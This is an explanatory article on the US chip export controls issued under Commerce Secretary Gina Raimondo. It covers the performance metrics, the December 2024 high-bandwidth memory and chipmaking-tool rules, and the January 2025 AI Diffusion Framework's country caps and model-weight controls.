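# Gina Raimondo's late-term chip export controls: the high-bandwidth memory rules and the AI Diffusion Framework

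## How US chip export controls worked before December 2024

Gina Raimondo was US Secretary of Commerce from 2021 to January 2025. In her last two months in office, her department issued two sets of export controls meant to limit who could build advanced artificial intelligence. The December 2024 rules restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to China. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. The January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips, capped exports to most countries, and controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced the framework and formally repealed it in November 2026.

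The high-bandwidth memory rules and the AI Diffusion Framework both built on earlier controls. Fortune (2025) reported when the framework came out that it built on curbs from 2023. Those curbs had fixed problems in the curbs of 2022. The earlier rules supplied nearly all the terms and most of the mechanisms used in the later ones.

### Raimondo and the Bureau of Industry and Security

Raimondo worked as a venture capitalist before Rhode Island elected her state treasurer and then, in 2014, governor. When Joe Biden offered her the Commerce Department in late 2020, she first thought, "What does the Commerce Secretary do?", she told CBS News in *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024). Until then, the job had mainly been to promote American business abroad. By 2024 she was distributing the CHIPS Act's subsidies for domestic chip factories and telling American companies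 which chips they could not sell to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Under Secretary Alan Estevez ran the bureau and reported to Raimondo. The bureau was small for the job. In December 2023, Raimondo said its budget was $200 million, "like the cost of a few fighter jets" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). She also said that about 100 of its staff worked on semiconductors (Fierce Sensors, *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*).

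The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes its controls into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country or to move between foreign countries. It issued the chip controls of 2022, 2023 and December 2024 as interim final rules, which take effect before BIS collects public comments. Companies complained about this, and BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile supercomputer parts.

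### How a licence requirement works

An export licence is BIS's permission to send a given item to a given buyer. Most goods don't need one. Whether a chip does depends on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a control number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The entry sets out technical limits, a reason for the control and the destinations it applies to. A seller checks the chip's data sheet against the limits and must apply for a licence if the chip reaches them and the buyer is in a listed destination. A foreign company must do the same if it re-exports the chip to a third country or transfers it to someone else in the same country. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips, so installing a chip in a server does not avoid the controls.

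BIS reviews each licence application under a policy that it publishes in advance. The policy may be a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review with no presumption either way. Licence exceptions let a seller ship without an individual licence if it meets set conditions.

US export rules sort destinations into country groups. The most relevant here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

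Other controls apply to particular buyers rather than whole countries. The Entity List names foreign organisations that, on specific evidence, have acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or pose a significant risk of doing so. Sales to them need extra licences, which BIS often refuses. Commerce, the department Raimondo led, chairs the committee that decides who is listed, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

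These controls would miss most AI chips if they stopped at the US border, because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has its chips made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. It applies if the maker used specified US technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment was made with them, if the product is one of the kinds BIS has named, and if it is going to a named destination, buyer or use. A chip that meets all these conditions needs a licence from Washington even if it is shipped from Taipei to Shanghai and never enters the United States. There are several such rules, each for its own combination of product and destination, and a product outside every combination is not covered.

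### Total processing performance

To control "advanced" chips BIS needed a number. The one it settled on is total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, of the multiply-and-add step (D = A × B + C) that makes up most of the work in a neural network. The 2 is there because manufacturers count that step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually just the figure on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Multiplying by it stops a chip that does many small, coarse calculations from looking more powerful than one that does fewer large ones.

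Take Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023. The specification sheet from Nvidia gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. The asterisk means "with sparsity", as the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains: the figure assumes a shortcut for data with many zeros in it, and without the shortcut it halves. BIS counts only the rate without it. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and Glenn Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on the chip, lists 989.4. So:

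989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the H100 does twice as many operations per second as at 16 bits, but each is half the length, so the TPP is the same. At 64 bits it does only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,300, but the highest TPP at any bit length is the one that counts. The H100's was more than three times the 2022 rule's limit of 4,800.

### October 2022: the first limits

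The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released the first of the modern chip controls on 7 October 2022. The rule created control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 and required licences to export the items they covered to China, under a presumption of denial. It added foreign direct product rules for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and extended US controls to more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the surveillance company SenseTime and several national supercomputing centres. To restrict China's ability to make its own chips, it also created 3B090, which covered certain chipmaking equipment. Exporters needed a licence to send any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations to a Chinese plant they knew was making advanced chips, and American citizens and residents needed one to help such a plant, even if no American goods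 were involved.

Officials justified the controls mostly on military grounds, citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and signals intelligence, but they also cited mass surveillance. They mentioned AI as one use of supercomputers. A year later, they were referring specifically to "frontier" models.

The 2022 limit applied only to chips that had both a processing figure of 4,800 or more, calculated in nearly the same way as TPP, and a link to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The H100's link runs at 900 gigabytes a second. A designer could therefore make a chip legal to export by slowing its link, without changing the processor.

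Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, for China as substitutes for the banned A100 and H100. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal. Training a large model takes many chips working together, so the slower links slowed training somewhat, but BIS officials concluded that such chips still offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

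### October 2023: closing the gap

BIS announced the replacement on 17 October 2023. It cut off two of Nvidia's key chips for China (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*). The new test replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic circuits. Officials wanted to stop buyers from getting round a limit on big chips by buying a larger number of small ones.

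A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Below that sat a second band:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Sellers of chips in this band could use a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing. They had to notify BIS before selling to China under it, and BIS had 25 days to object.

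These limits were much tighter. A designer who trimmed a chip to a TPP of 4,700 would need a very large chip, with more than 790 square millimetres of silicon, to keep the density under 5.92, and it would still fall in the notification band. Avoiding the rule altogether meant giving up substantial computing power, but it was still possible. A large chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density below 3.2 needed no licence under 3A090.

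The rules were lighter for gaming chips and others not designed or marketed for data centres. Companies could export these freely if their total processing performance was below 4,800, and had to notify the US government first if it was higher. Nvidia's best gaming chip was above the threshold, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company had released a compliant replacement by December 2023.

The new rule also extended the controls beyond China and Macau, which the 2022 rule covered, to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, so it began to consider where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters. CSET says BIS had never before done this to prevent circumvention. The table shows what the rules meant for an H100. It uses CSET's analysis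 except in the last row, which follows from the same rules.

| Buyer of an H100 | Licence needed? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any company in China | Yes | Refusal |
| Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Refusal |
| Subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Approval |
| Tencent subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Case by case |
| German company in Germany | No | Free to ship |

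### "The very next day"

Within weeks Nvidia had three more chips ready for China, the H20, L20 and L2. On 2 December 2023, Raimondo told the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Nine days later she sounded friendlier, telling Reuters in an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail (2023) that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most AI chips would go to commercial uses. But she said Nvidia could not ship its most powerful chips, which would let China train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. She called Nvidia "a good partner" in a Bloomberg interview the same day, reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia’s AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says*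 (2023), and added, "We look at every spec of every new chip."

Raimondo's two positions are compatible because she wanted to keep China from training frontier models and was content for it to have AI chips for other uses. But the rules restrict chips based on their specifications, not on how a buyer uses them. When CBS pointed out that banks and hospitals also use advanced chips, Raimondo replied that nuclear weapons and surveillance systems use them too. Her reply was true but didn't explain which chips should be restricted.

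BIS had never moved nearly as fast as Raimondo threatened to. Nvidia was already working around the first rule in November 2022, and BIS took eleven months to fix it. Raimondo seems to have known that revising the specifications would not stop companies from designing around them. "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line," she complained at the same forum, where she asked the industry to follow the purpose of the controls and not just their wording.

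### What the rules still missed

One omission was high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which fell far below the limits in 3A090 because TPP measures calculations and the area used for performance density excludes memory stacks. The 2023 rule used such memory mainly as a warning sign, requiring a factory to examine its customer more closely if asked to make a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A Chinese firm with a domestic processor could still buy the memory to go with it.

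Chipmaking tools made outside the United States were another gap in the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had foreign direct product rules for advanced chips and supercomputers, but none specifically for chipmaking equipment until its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). By then, officials wrote, China was building extra factories and funding its own toolmakers. In 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. She took the chip's quality, "years behind" American designs, as proof that the controls worked. But its existence could equally suggest that Chinese factories still had good enough machines.

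Chips could also still reach China through third countries. Exporting an H100 to a country outside the controlled groups required a licence only if the exporter knew that a party to the deal was a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A local middleman who did not disclose the final customer could therefore buy the chips without a licence. Shipping them on to China would be illegal, but BIS had to detect the shipment to enforce the rule.

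A Chinese company could also use H100s without owning them. It could rent time on them from an American cloud provider, or from one in any other country not under a US arms embargo, and only data would cross a border. In 2023, BIS asked for comments on possible rules to address this, such as requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. CSET expected restrictions on rented computing within about a year.

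## The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before the Biden administration left office, Raimondo's department moved to close two of these gaps: sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its own, and sales of chipmaking tools made outside the United States. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), Raimondo called the package "the culmination of the Biden-Harris Administration's targeted approach" and said no administration had been tougher in using export controls against China's military modernisation. The bureau said the controls were meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to hold back its efforts to build its own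 chip industry.

### Why AI chips need high-bandwidth memory

Running an AI model means reading its weights from memory over and over, and the processor sits idle if they arrive too slowly. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Nvidia rates its memory at 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip has to perform about 295 operations on every byte it reads to stay busy. When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip performs only one operation per byte, because for each word or part of a word it reads each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Operators serve many users at once to use each weight they read for more operations, but with slow memory the processor would still be idle much of the time.

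HBM is fast because wiring runs through vertical holes in its stacked chips and because it sits right beside the processor. It makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

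Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Huawei, which designs China's Ascend AI chips, bought its HBM from them, mostly from Samsung. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make the logic for an Ascend chip, but the chip still needed imported memory. Restricting that memory gave Washington a way to limit Chinese AI chips without stopping SMIC. Because Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American tools, the existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing could cover their sales too.

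### How the memory control works

BIS added the control to the entry for AI chips, as paragraph 3A090.c. It depends on a new measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The area used is that of the memory package, or of the stack if it has no package. Memory with a density above 2 needs a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. As with performance density, dividing by area stops designers from getting round the limit by using more stacks that are smaller and slower. The control also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard if its density exceeds the limit.

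HBM3E, the generation Nvidia was about to adopt for its new products, moves roughly 1,200 gigabytes per second from a stack measuring about 11 by 11 millimetres:

1,200 ÷ 121 ≈ 9.9

That is almost five times the limit of 2. The same stack would have to cover 600 square millimetres to meet it. An early HBM2 stack, from 2016, delivers about 256 gigabytes per second from 92 square millimetres, a density of 2.8. It also needs a licence, but it might qualify for an exception.

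The licence requirement applies to exports to China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to companies headquartered there wherever they operate. Huawei, for example, can't avoid it by buying the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS presumes that it will deny licence applications, except those for a foreign company's operations inside China, which it presumes it will approve. The memory control covers fewer countries than the one on AI chips. Of the countries that BIS added to the chip rules in 2023, it covers only those under a US arms embargo, unless the buyer is a Chinese company or another restriction applies.

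The rule requires a licence for memory with a density starting at 2, but License Exception HBM allows some sales below 3.3. CSIS gives the control's threshold as 3.3 instead of 2, and 3.3 is roughly where the practical ban begins. Officials told CSIS they meant to let HBM2 through with strict checks. To use the exception, the seller must be headquartered in the United States or a close partner country and have no Chinese parent. It must sell directly to the company designing the finished chip and ship directly to the plant that will package it. The exception excludes distributors and packaging plants in China where advanced chips are made.

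BIS was worried that memory would go missing before it reached the chip designer. A packaging company headquartered in the United States or a partner country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the memory seller, who counts the memory units inside them. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1 percent, the seller must stop further shipments until it has explained the difference. A seller that can't explain the difference has 60 days to report it to BIS.

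The exception's main condition is that the finished product generally must not reach the limits for AI chips. CSIS suggests that Huawei could keep using legally bought HBM2, but it could not do so under the exception for its Ascend chips if they are over those limits. The exception also excludes buyers whom other rules bar from receiving the memory.

Memory already packaged with a processor is outside 3A090.c if the product's main function is processing, and the ordinary chip limits apply instead. The December rule therefore left it legal to sell Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, even though Chinese chip designers could no longer buy the HBM3 it contained separately. Nvidia opposed the administration's chip controls, but this one put its Chinese competitors at a disadvantage. BIS later began to consider the memory inside finished chips as well. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry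 and Security (2026) opened case-by-case review of sales to China for chips such as Nvidia's H200, provided that total processing performance was below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### The chipmaking tools

Banning memory sales would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own. BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. The tools include machines for etching, depositing thin films, printing circuit patterns (lithography), and inspecting and cleaning wafers.

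Some of these controls target HBM. One covers machines that etch the vertical holes for stacked chips, if the machines can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, cut more than 7 microns a minute and keep the depth uniform to within 2 percent across the wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these figures to cover advanced packaging but not older processes. Another control covers machines that thin the back of a wafer until the holes show.

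BIS also changed its definition of an advanced memory chip. The old definition depended on the size of the chip's features, so a factory could make much denser memory by stacking layers or using more compact cells without meeting the definition. The new one covers any chip whose memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square microns, or that stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, counting the whole stack. A Chinese factory whose chips meet the definition falls under the 2022 restrictions on supplying advanced chip plants.

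Other additions were meant to hinder multipatterning, a technique that prints a circuit in several passes so that older lithography machines can make finer features. SMIC used it to make 7-nanometre chips without the extreme ultraviolet machines that it cannot buy. The new software controls cover programs that help less advanced machines make advanced chips. BIS also clarified that a software key needs the same permission as the program it unlocks, so a Chinese company that already has a controlled program may be unable to use it once its licence runs out.

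### Tools made abroad

Chinese companies had kept buying tools made outside the United States with American technology or components. BIS responded with two new foreign direct product rules. The equipment rule applies to a list of advanced tools if the seller knows they are going to China or another arms-embargoed destination. The Footnote 5 rule applies to a longer list, including tools useful for older chips, if a party to the deal is marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS uses that mark for companies it links to China's efforts to make advanced chips.

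Both rules can apply to a foreign tool if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. BIS had concluded from supply-chain data that practically every chip factory uses such equipment, so it told exporters to treat any chip in a tool as a warning sign that the rules apply. CSIS called this a "remarkable expansion" that could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world.

BIS also removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content in these tools. US rules normally apply to a foreign product only if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold is now zero for covered tools that contain an American chip and are going to these destinations and companies.

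The government was relying on companies in allied countries to comply, because they have more to lose from breaking US law than Chinese toolmakers do. It did not expect the Chinese companies to comply. It exempted many of the allied companies through a list of 33 countries that includes Japan and most of the European Union. The exemption was meant to reward governments such as those of Japan and the Netherlands for adopting similar controls. The list omits South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which all have important roles in the equipment industry. A country can also earn an exemption from the equipment rule by controlling the same tools under the same licensing policy.

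The exemption depends partly on where the tool ships from and partly on where the seller has its headquarters. Here is how the rules apply to four sales of foreign-made tools:

| Seller and place of shipment | Advanced tool, to any buyer in China | Tool on the longer list, to a Footnote 5 company |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | Exempt | Exempt |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence for one category only (3B993), unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
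| Japanese company, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence for 3B993 only |
| Malaysian company, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence for most of the list |

Category 3B993 contains tools that can make both older and advanced chips, including some lithography machines. A Japanese or Dutch company therefore has less to gain from moving production abroad to avoid its own government's controls. This mattered in the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML had threatened to leave in early 2024. American companies that had expanded factories in places like Malaysia lost a way to keep selling to China.

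When she set rules, Raimondo told the Reagan National Defense Forum on 7 December 2024, "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. Officials told CSIS that the exemption gave South Korea a reason to join the US agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS was less sure, because South Korea might prefer that Washington impose the controls, which would give China less reason to retaliate against South Korea.

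### The Entity List and China's response

Most of the 140 additions to the Entity List were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. The rest included chip factories and investment companies, and some of the additions were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. BIS also changed 14 existing entries. In theory, the earlier restrictions on helping advanced chip production already covered much of what these companies were doing, but to apply them an exporter had to know what happened inside the factory. SMIC and others had obtained American equipment through shell companies, according to CSIS's industry sources. A list of names is easier to apply, especially for allied governments with fewer export control staff.

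China's commerce ministry responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have uses in electronics and military equipment. In November 2025, during a trade truce with Washington, the ministry suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. China also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia a week after the rules came out. Foreign officials told CSIS that Chinese diplomats had privately admitted that such cases were retaliation for export controls.

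### Delay and omitted companies

CSIS supported the purpose of the controls but thought they came too late. Reuters had reported in late July 2024 that HBM was a likely target, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August. After publishing the rule, BIS gave sellers until 31 December to comply with the memory control, so Chinese buyers had five months after the Reuters report to stockpile HBM. BIS said the later compliance dates gave companies time to classify their products and prepare.

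CSIS also objected that CXMT, China's strongest maker of ordinary memory chips, was not on the Entity List. The company had reportedly started buying equipment for HBM in February 2024 and had raised its total output from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. According to an unconfirmed report in DigiTimes Asia, Japan argued strongly against listing CXMT, which was a major customer for equipment companies. The new controls on etching tools still applied to CXMT. The older restrictions on advanced production did too, but they depend on exporters knowing what the company is making. Its expansion in ordinary memory gave it a legitimate reason to buy many of the tools it would also need for HBM.

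BIS did add another memory company, XMC, to the list, but with an exception that let it keep buying some equipment for older chips. CSIS considered this an even greater risk because XMC was reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM. To limit the risk, BIS bars sellers using the exception from supplying the most sensitive tools and requires them to notify it 45 days before shipping and to confirm every year that the factory isn't using their equipment for advanced chips. These conditions would make diversion riskier for XMC, but they rely heavily on suppliers to detect misuse by a customer with a strong motive to mislead them.

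### Effects and current status

The effect of the memory control is hard to separate from that of the controls on logic chips, because an AI chip needs both memory and logic. SMIC had once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but CSIS found that it was making only tens of thousands, at the low end of that range, when the December rules came out. Huawei had also been getting logic chips from Taiwan's TSMC through shell companies, until Washington ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping AI chips to China. A stockpile of memory lasts longer while logic chips are scarce. If SMIC's output grows, Huawei will use up the stockpile faster and the memory control will matter more.

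China's own production could eventually make the control irrelevant. CXMT openly planned to mass-produce HBM2 and, according to some 2024 reports, was already doing so. It would still have been well behind, since Nvidia was by then moving to HBM3E. But China's lack of extreme ultraviolet machines is a smaller obstacle in memory than in logic. Micron was competitive without them and did not plan to use them until 2025.

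CSIS expected large-scale HBM smuggling to be hard to prevent. It also noted that a Chinese customer willing to buy a Huawei chip with smuggled memory might do better to buy a smuggled Nvidia chip, which is faster and has its memory already attached. The Information, a technology news site, had already found at least eight networks smuggling Nvidia chips, each with deals worth more than $100 million.

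The memory control appears to have still been in force in late 2026. In November, BIS issued a new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers the chips in 3A090 but expressly excludes 3A090.c, the memory paragraph. BIS would have had no reason to exclude that paragraph if it had already abolished it. The same rule kept the foreign direct product rule that extends the control to Samsung and SK Hynix. A temporary licence lets foreign companies continue to assemble and test products containing HBM in China, mainly for use elsewhere. Under the December 2024 rule, it was due to expire on 31 December 2026.

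## The January 2025 framework: worldwide licences, country caps and control of model weights

Under the December rules, chips could still reach China through third countries, and Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed both gaps in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The framework also had a wider aim than earlier controls, which tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China. BIS wanted the large clusters that train the most capable AI models to stay in the United States and countries it trusted, and the models' weights to stay in secure buildings.

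### A licence for every destination

Before the framework, a seller could ship an H100 to most of the world without a licence unless it knew that a Chinese company was involved. The framework required a licence to ship chips in the top band of 3A090, such as the H100, or computers containing them, to any destination. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so an H100 going from Taiwan to Brazil also needed an American licence.

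As in 2023, BIS was worried about Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted to know where advanced chips were going and who was using them.

The new limits mostly did not apply to weaker chips. The second band of 3A090 kept its old list of destinations, and an existing exception allowed gaming chips to go anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries and their companies. Nvidia's H20, which sits below both bands, did not count towards any of the new caps. A new exception let private manufacturers outside the arms-embargoed countries import chips to develop, build or store products, so chips sent to a server factory in Malaysia would not count towards Malaysia's cap. These manufacturers had to keep a count of the chips coming in and going out.

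### Three groups of countries

The licence requirement mattered more for some countries than for others. Newspapers called the three groups of countries "tiers", which is not the rule's term for them.

The first group was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments acted against diversion and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A buyer located and headquartered in this group could import any number of chips under a licence exception. It had to sign one certificate promising that, without BIS's permission, it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies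 for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the total processing performance (TPP) of the buyer's chips reached 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

For the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS changed nothing. It still presumed that it would refuse a licence, including for their companies' operations elsewhere.

Every other country fell into the middle group and had the same default cap, whether it was as small as Luxembourg or as large as India. Buyers in these countries had several ways to get chips.

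### Small orders

A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each. The limit applied to the parent company that ultimately owned the chips, so ordering through subsidiaries did not raise it. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

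The limit covered purchases from all sellers together, but no seller could see what the others had shipped, so each had to rely on the buyer's word. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said the buyer must certify that the new order would not take it over the limit. But the statement set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) has the buyer confirm only that it has not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year. A company that already had 1,600 H100s could truthfully sign it and order 1,600 more, which would break the limit. BIS would hear of the second order in advance if the chips went in large shipments. If the seller split the order into shipments of fewer than 200 H100s, BIS might learn of it only from its copy of the buyer's statement, which could arrive up to 30 days after the chips had shipped. Front companies that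 hid their common owner would each appear to have their own allowance.

### The national allocation

Larger orders needed a licence. By default, BIS would approve applications until the chips licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. It would refuse applications after that. The limit covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Chips bought before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke, got lost or left the country were subtracted from the total. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four, which made it harder to reserve allocation for chips that had no buyer yet. BIS promised to publish running totals on a web page, which it last updated on 10 February 2025.

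A government could get up to double its country's allocation, or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. No country had given such assurances when the rule came out. A company that wanted more than the allocation allowed could prompt talks by naming the relevant foreign officials in its licence application.

The text leaves some doubt about how the cap worked. In one passage, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would add up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which would make the cap annual, but the regulation itself makes the total cumulative. It is even less clear how the cap applied to allied companies. An American company applying to put chips in Brazil fell under both a provision that presumed approval for companies headquartered in the first group, without mentioning a cap, and another that capped all exports to countries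 like Brazil. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* supports applying the cap, since its answers to common questions count anything licensed to a company without approved-operator status against the host country.

### Approved data centre operators

In October 2024, BIS had created the Data Center Validated End User status, which let approved data centres import chips without a licence for each shipment. The framework split this status into two kinds.

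A *universal* operator had to have its headquarters in the first group. One approval let it build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries and Macau, with 180 days' notice to BIS before sending chips to a new one. Its limits were shares of all the AI computing power it owned, including that of its parent and subsidiaries:

- no more than 25 percent outside the first group
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the first group
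- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would therefore have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 across the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

A *national* operator could come from either the first or the middle group but needed separate approval for each country. BIS set a limit on the total computing power each company could have installed there:

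| Period | Limit in millions of TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
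| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS chose these limits to keep each operator about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Chips sent to approved operators of either kind did not count against the national allocation, so the national cap applied only to buyers without approval. BIS set no limit on how many approved operators a country could have. By 2027, one approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as all the licensed buyers in its country combined.

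In exchange, operators had to accept close supervision. They could have no ties to the militaries or military intelligence services that US export rules restrict, and had to show they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. They had to report their chips twice a year and open their records to BIS. A national operator also had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested timing the replies between the data centre and nearby secure servers. A signal takes time to travel, so a very quick reply shows the hardware is close by.

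### An order for 60,000 H100s

Suppose buyers in Brazil want 60,000 H100s, about 950 million TPP. No single small order comes close, and the total is about 10,000 chips more than Brazil's allocation. These were the options:

| Route | H100s allowed | What 60,000 would take |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 per buyer per year | 36 buyers with different owners, if they want all the chips within a year |
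| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the country to the end of 2027 | Not possible by this route alone |
| Licences after a government agreement | Up to 100,000 for the country | Assurances from Brazil, and an increase of at least 20 percent |
| National operator | 60,000 from the second quarter of 2025 | BIS approval of the company and its security, and possibly an agreement between the governments |
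| Universal operator | 7 percent of the company's computing power | An American or allied company with the equivalent of about 857,000 H100s |

Buyers in Brazil could also combine routes. If licensed buyers took the whole allocation, two other companies could bring in the last 10,000 chips by each ordering 1,700 a year from 2025 to 2027. But that would take three years and leave the chips with several owners, so it would not help anyone who wanted 60,000 chips in one cluster.

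For a single cluster, the national operator route looks the most practical. The order would fit almost exactly within the limit for the second quarter of 2025 and easily within it after that. It is less certain whether the company could qualify without its government's involvement. Under one part of the rule, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national operator, but another part makes an agreement between the governments a condition. If an agreement is required, Brazil would have to negotiate with Washington anyway, and could ask for a larger national allocation at the same time.

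A universal operator would not need its own agreement with Brazil, but the 7 percent limit would make the order hard to fill. A company with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s could place only 28,000 there. Several such companies could together supply 60,000, but foreign firms would own the chips.

### Control of model weights

A country that obtains a trained model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, not a cluster to train it. BIS therefore added an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It left out models trained with less computation because companies already stored the weights of such models around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

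BIS showed how to count the operations with a simple network of N weights. For each item of training data, the network performs about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. With D items of data:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

The same formula gives a rough estimate for large language models. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion words or parts of words would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

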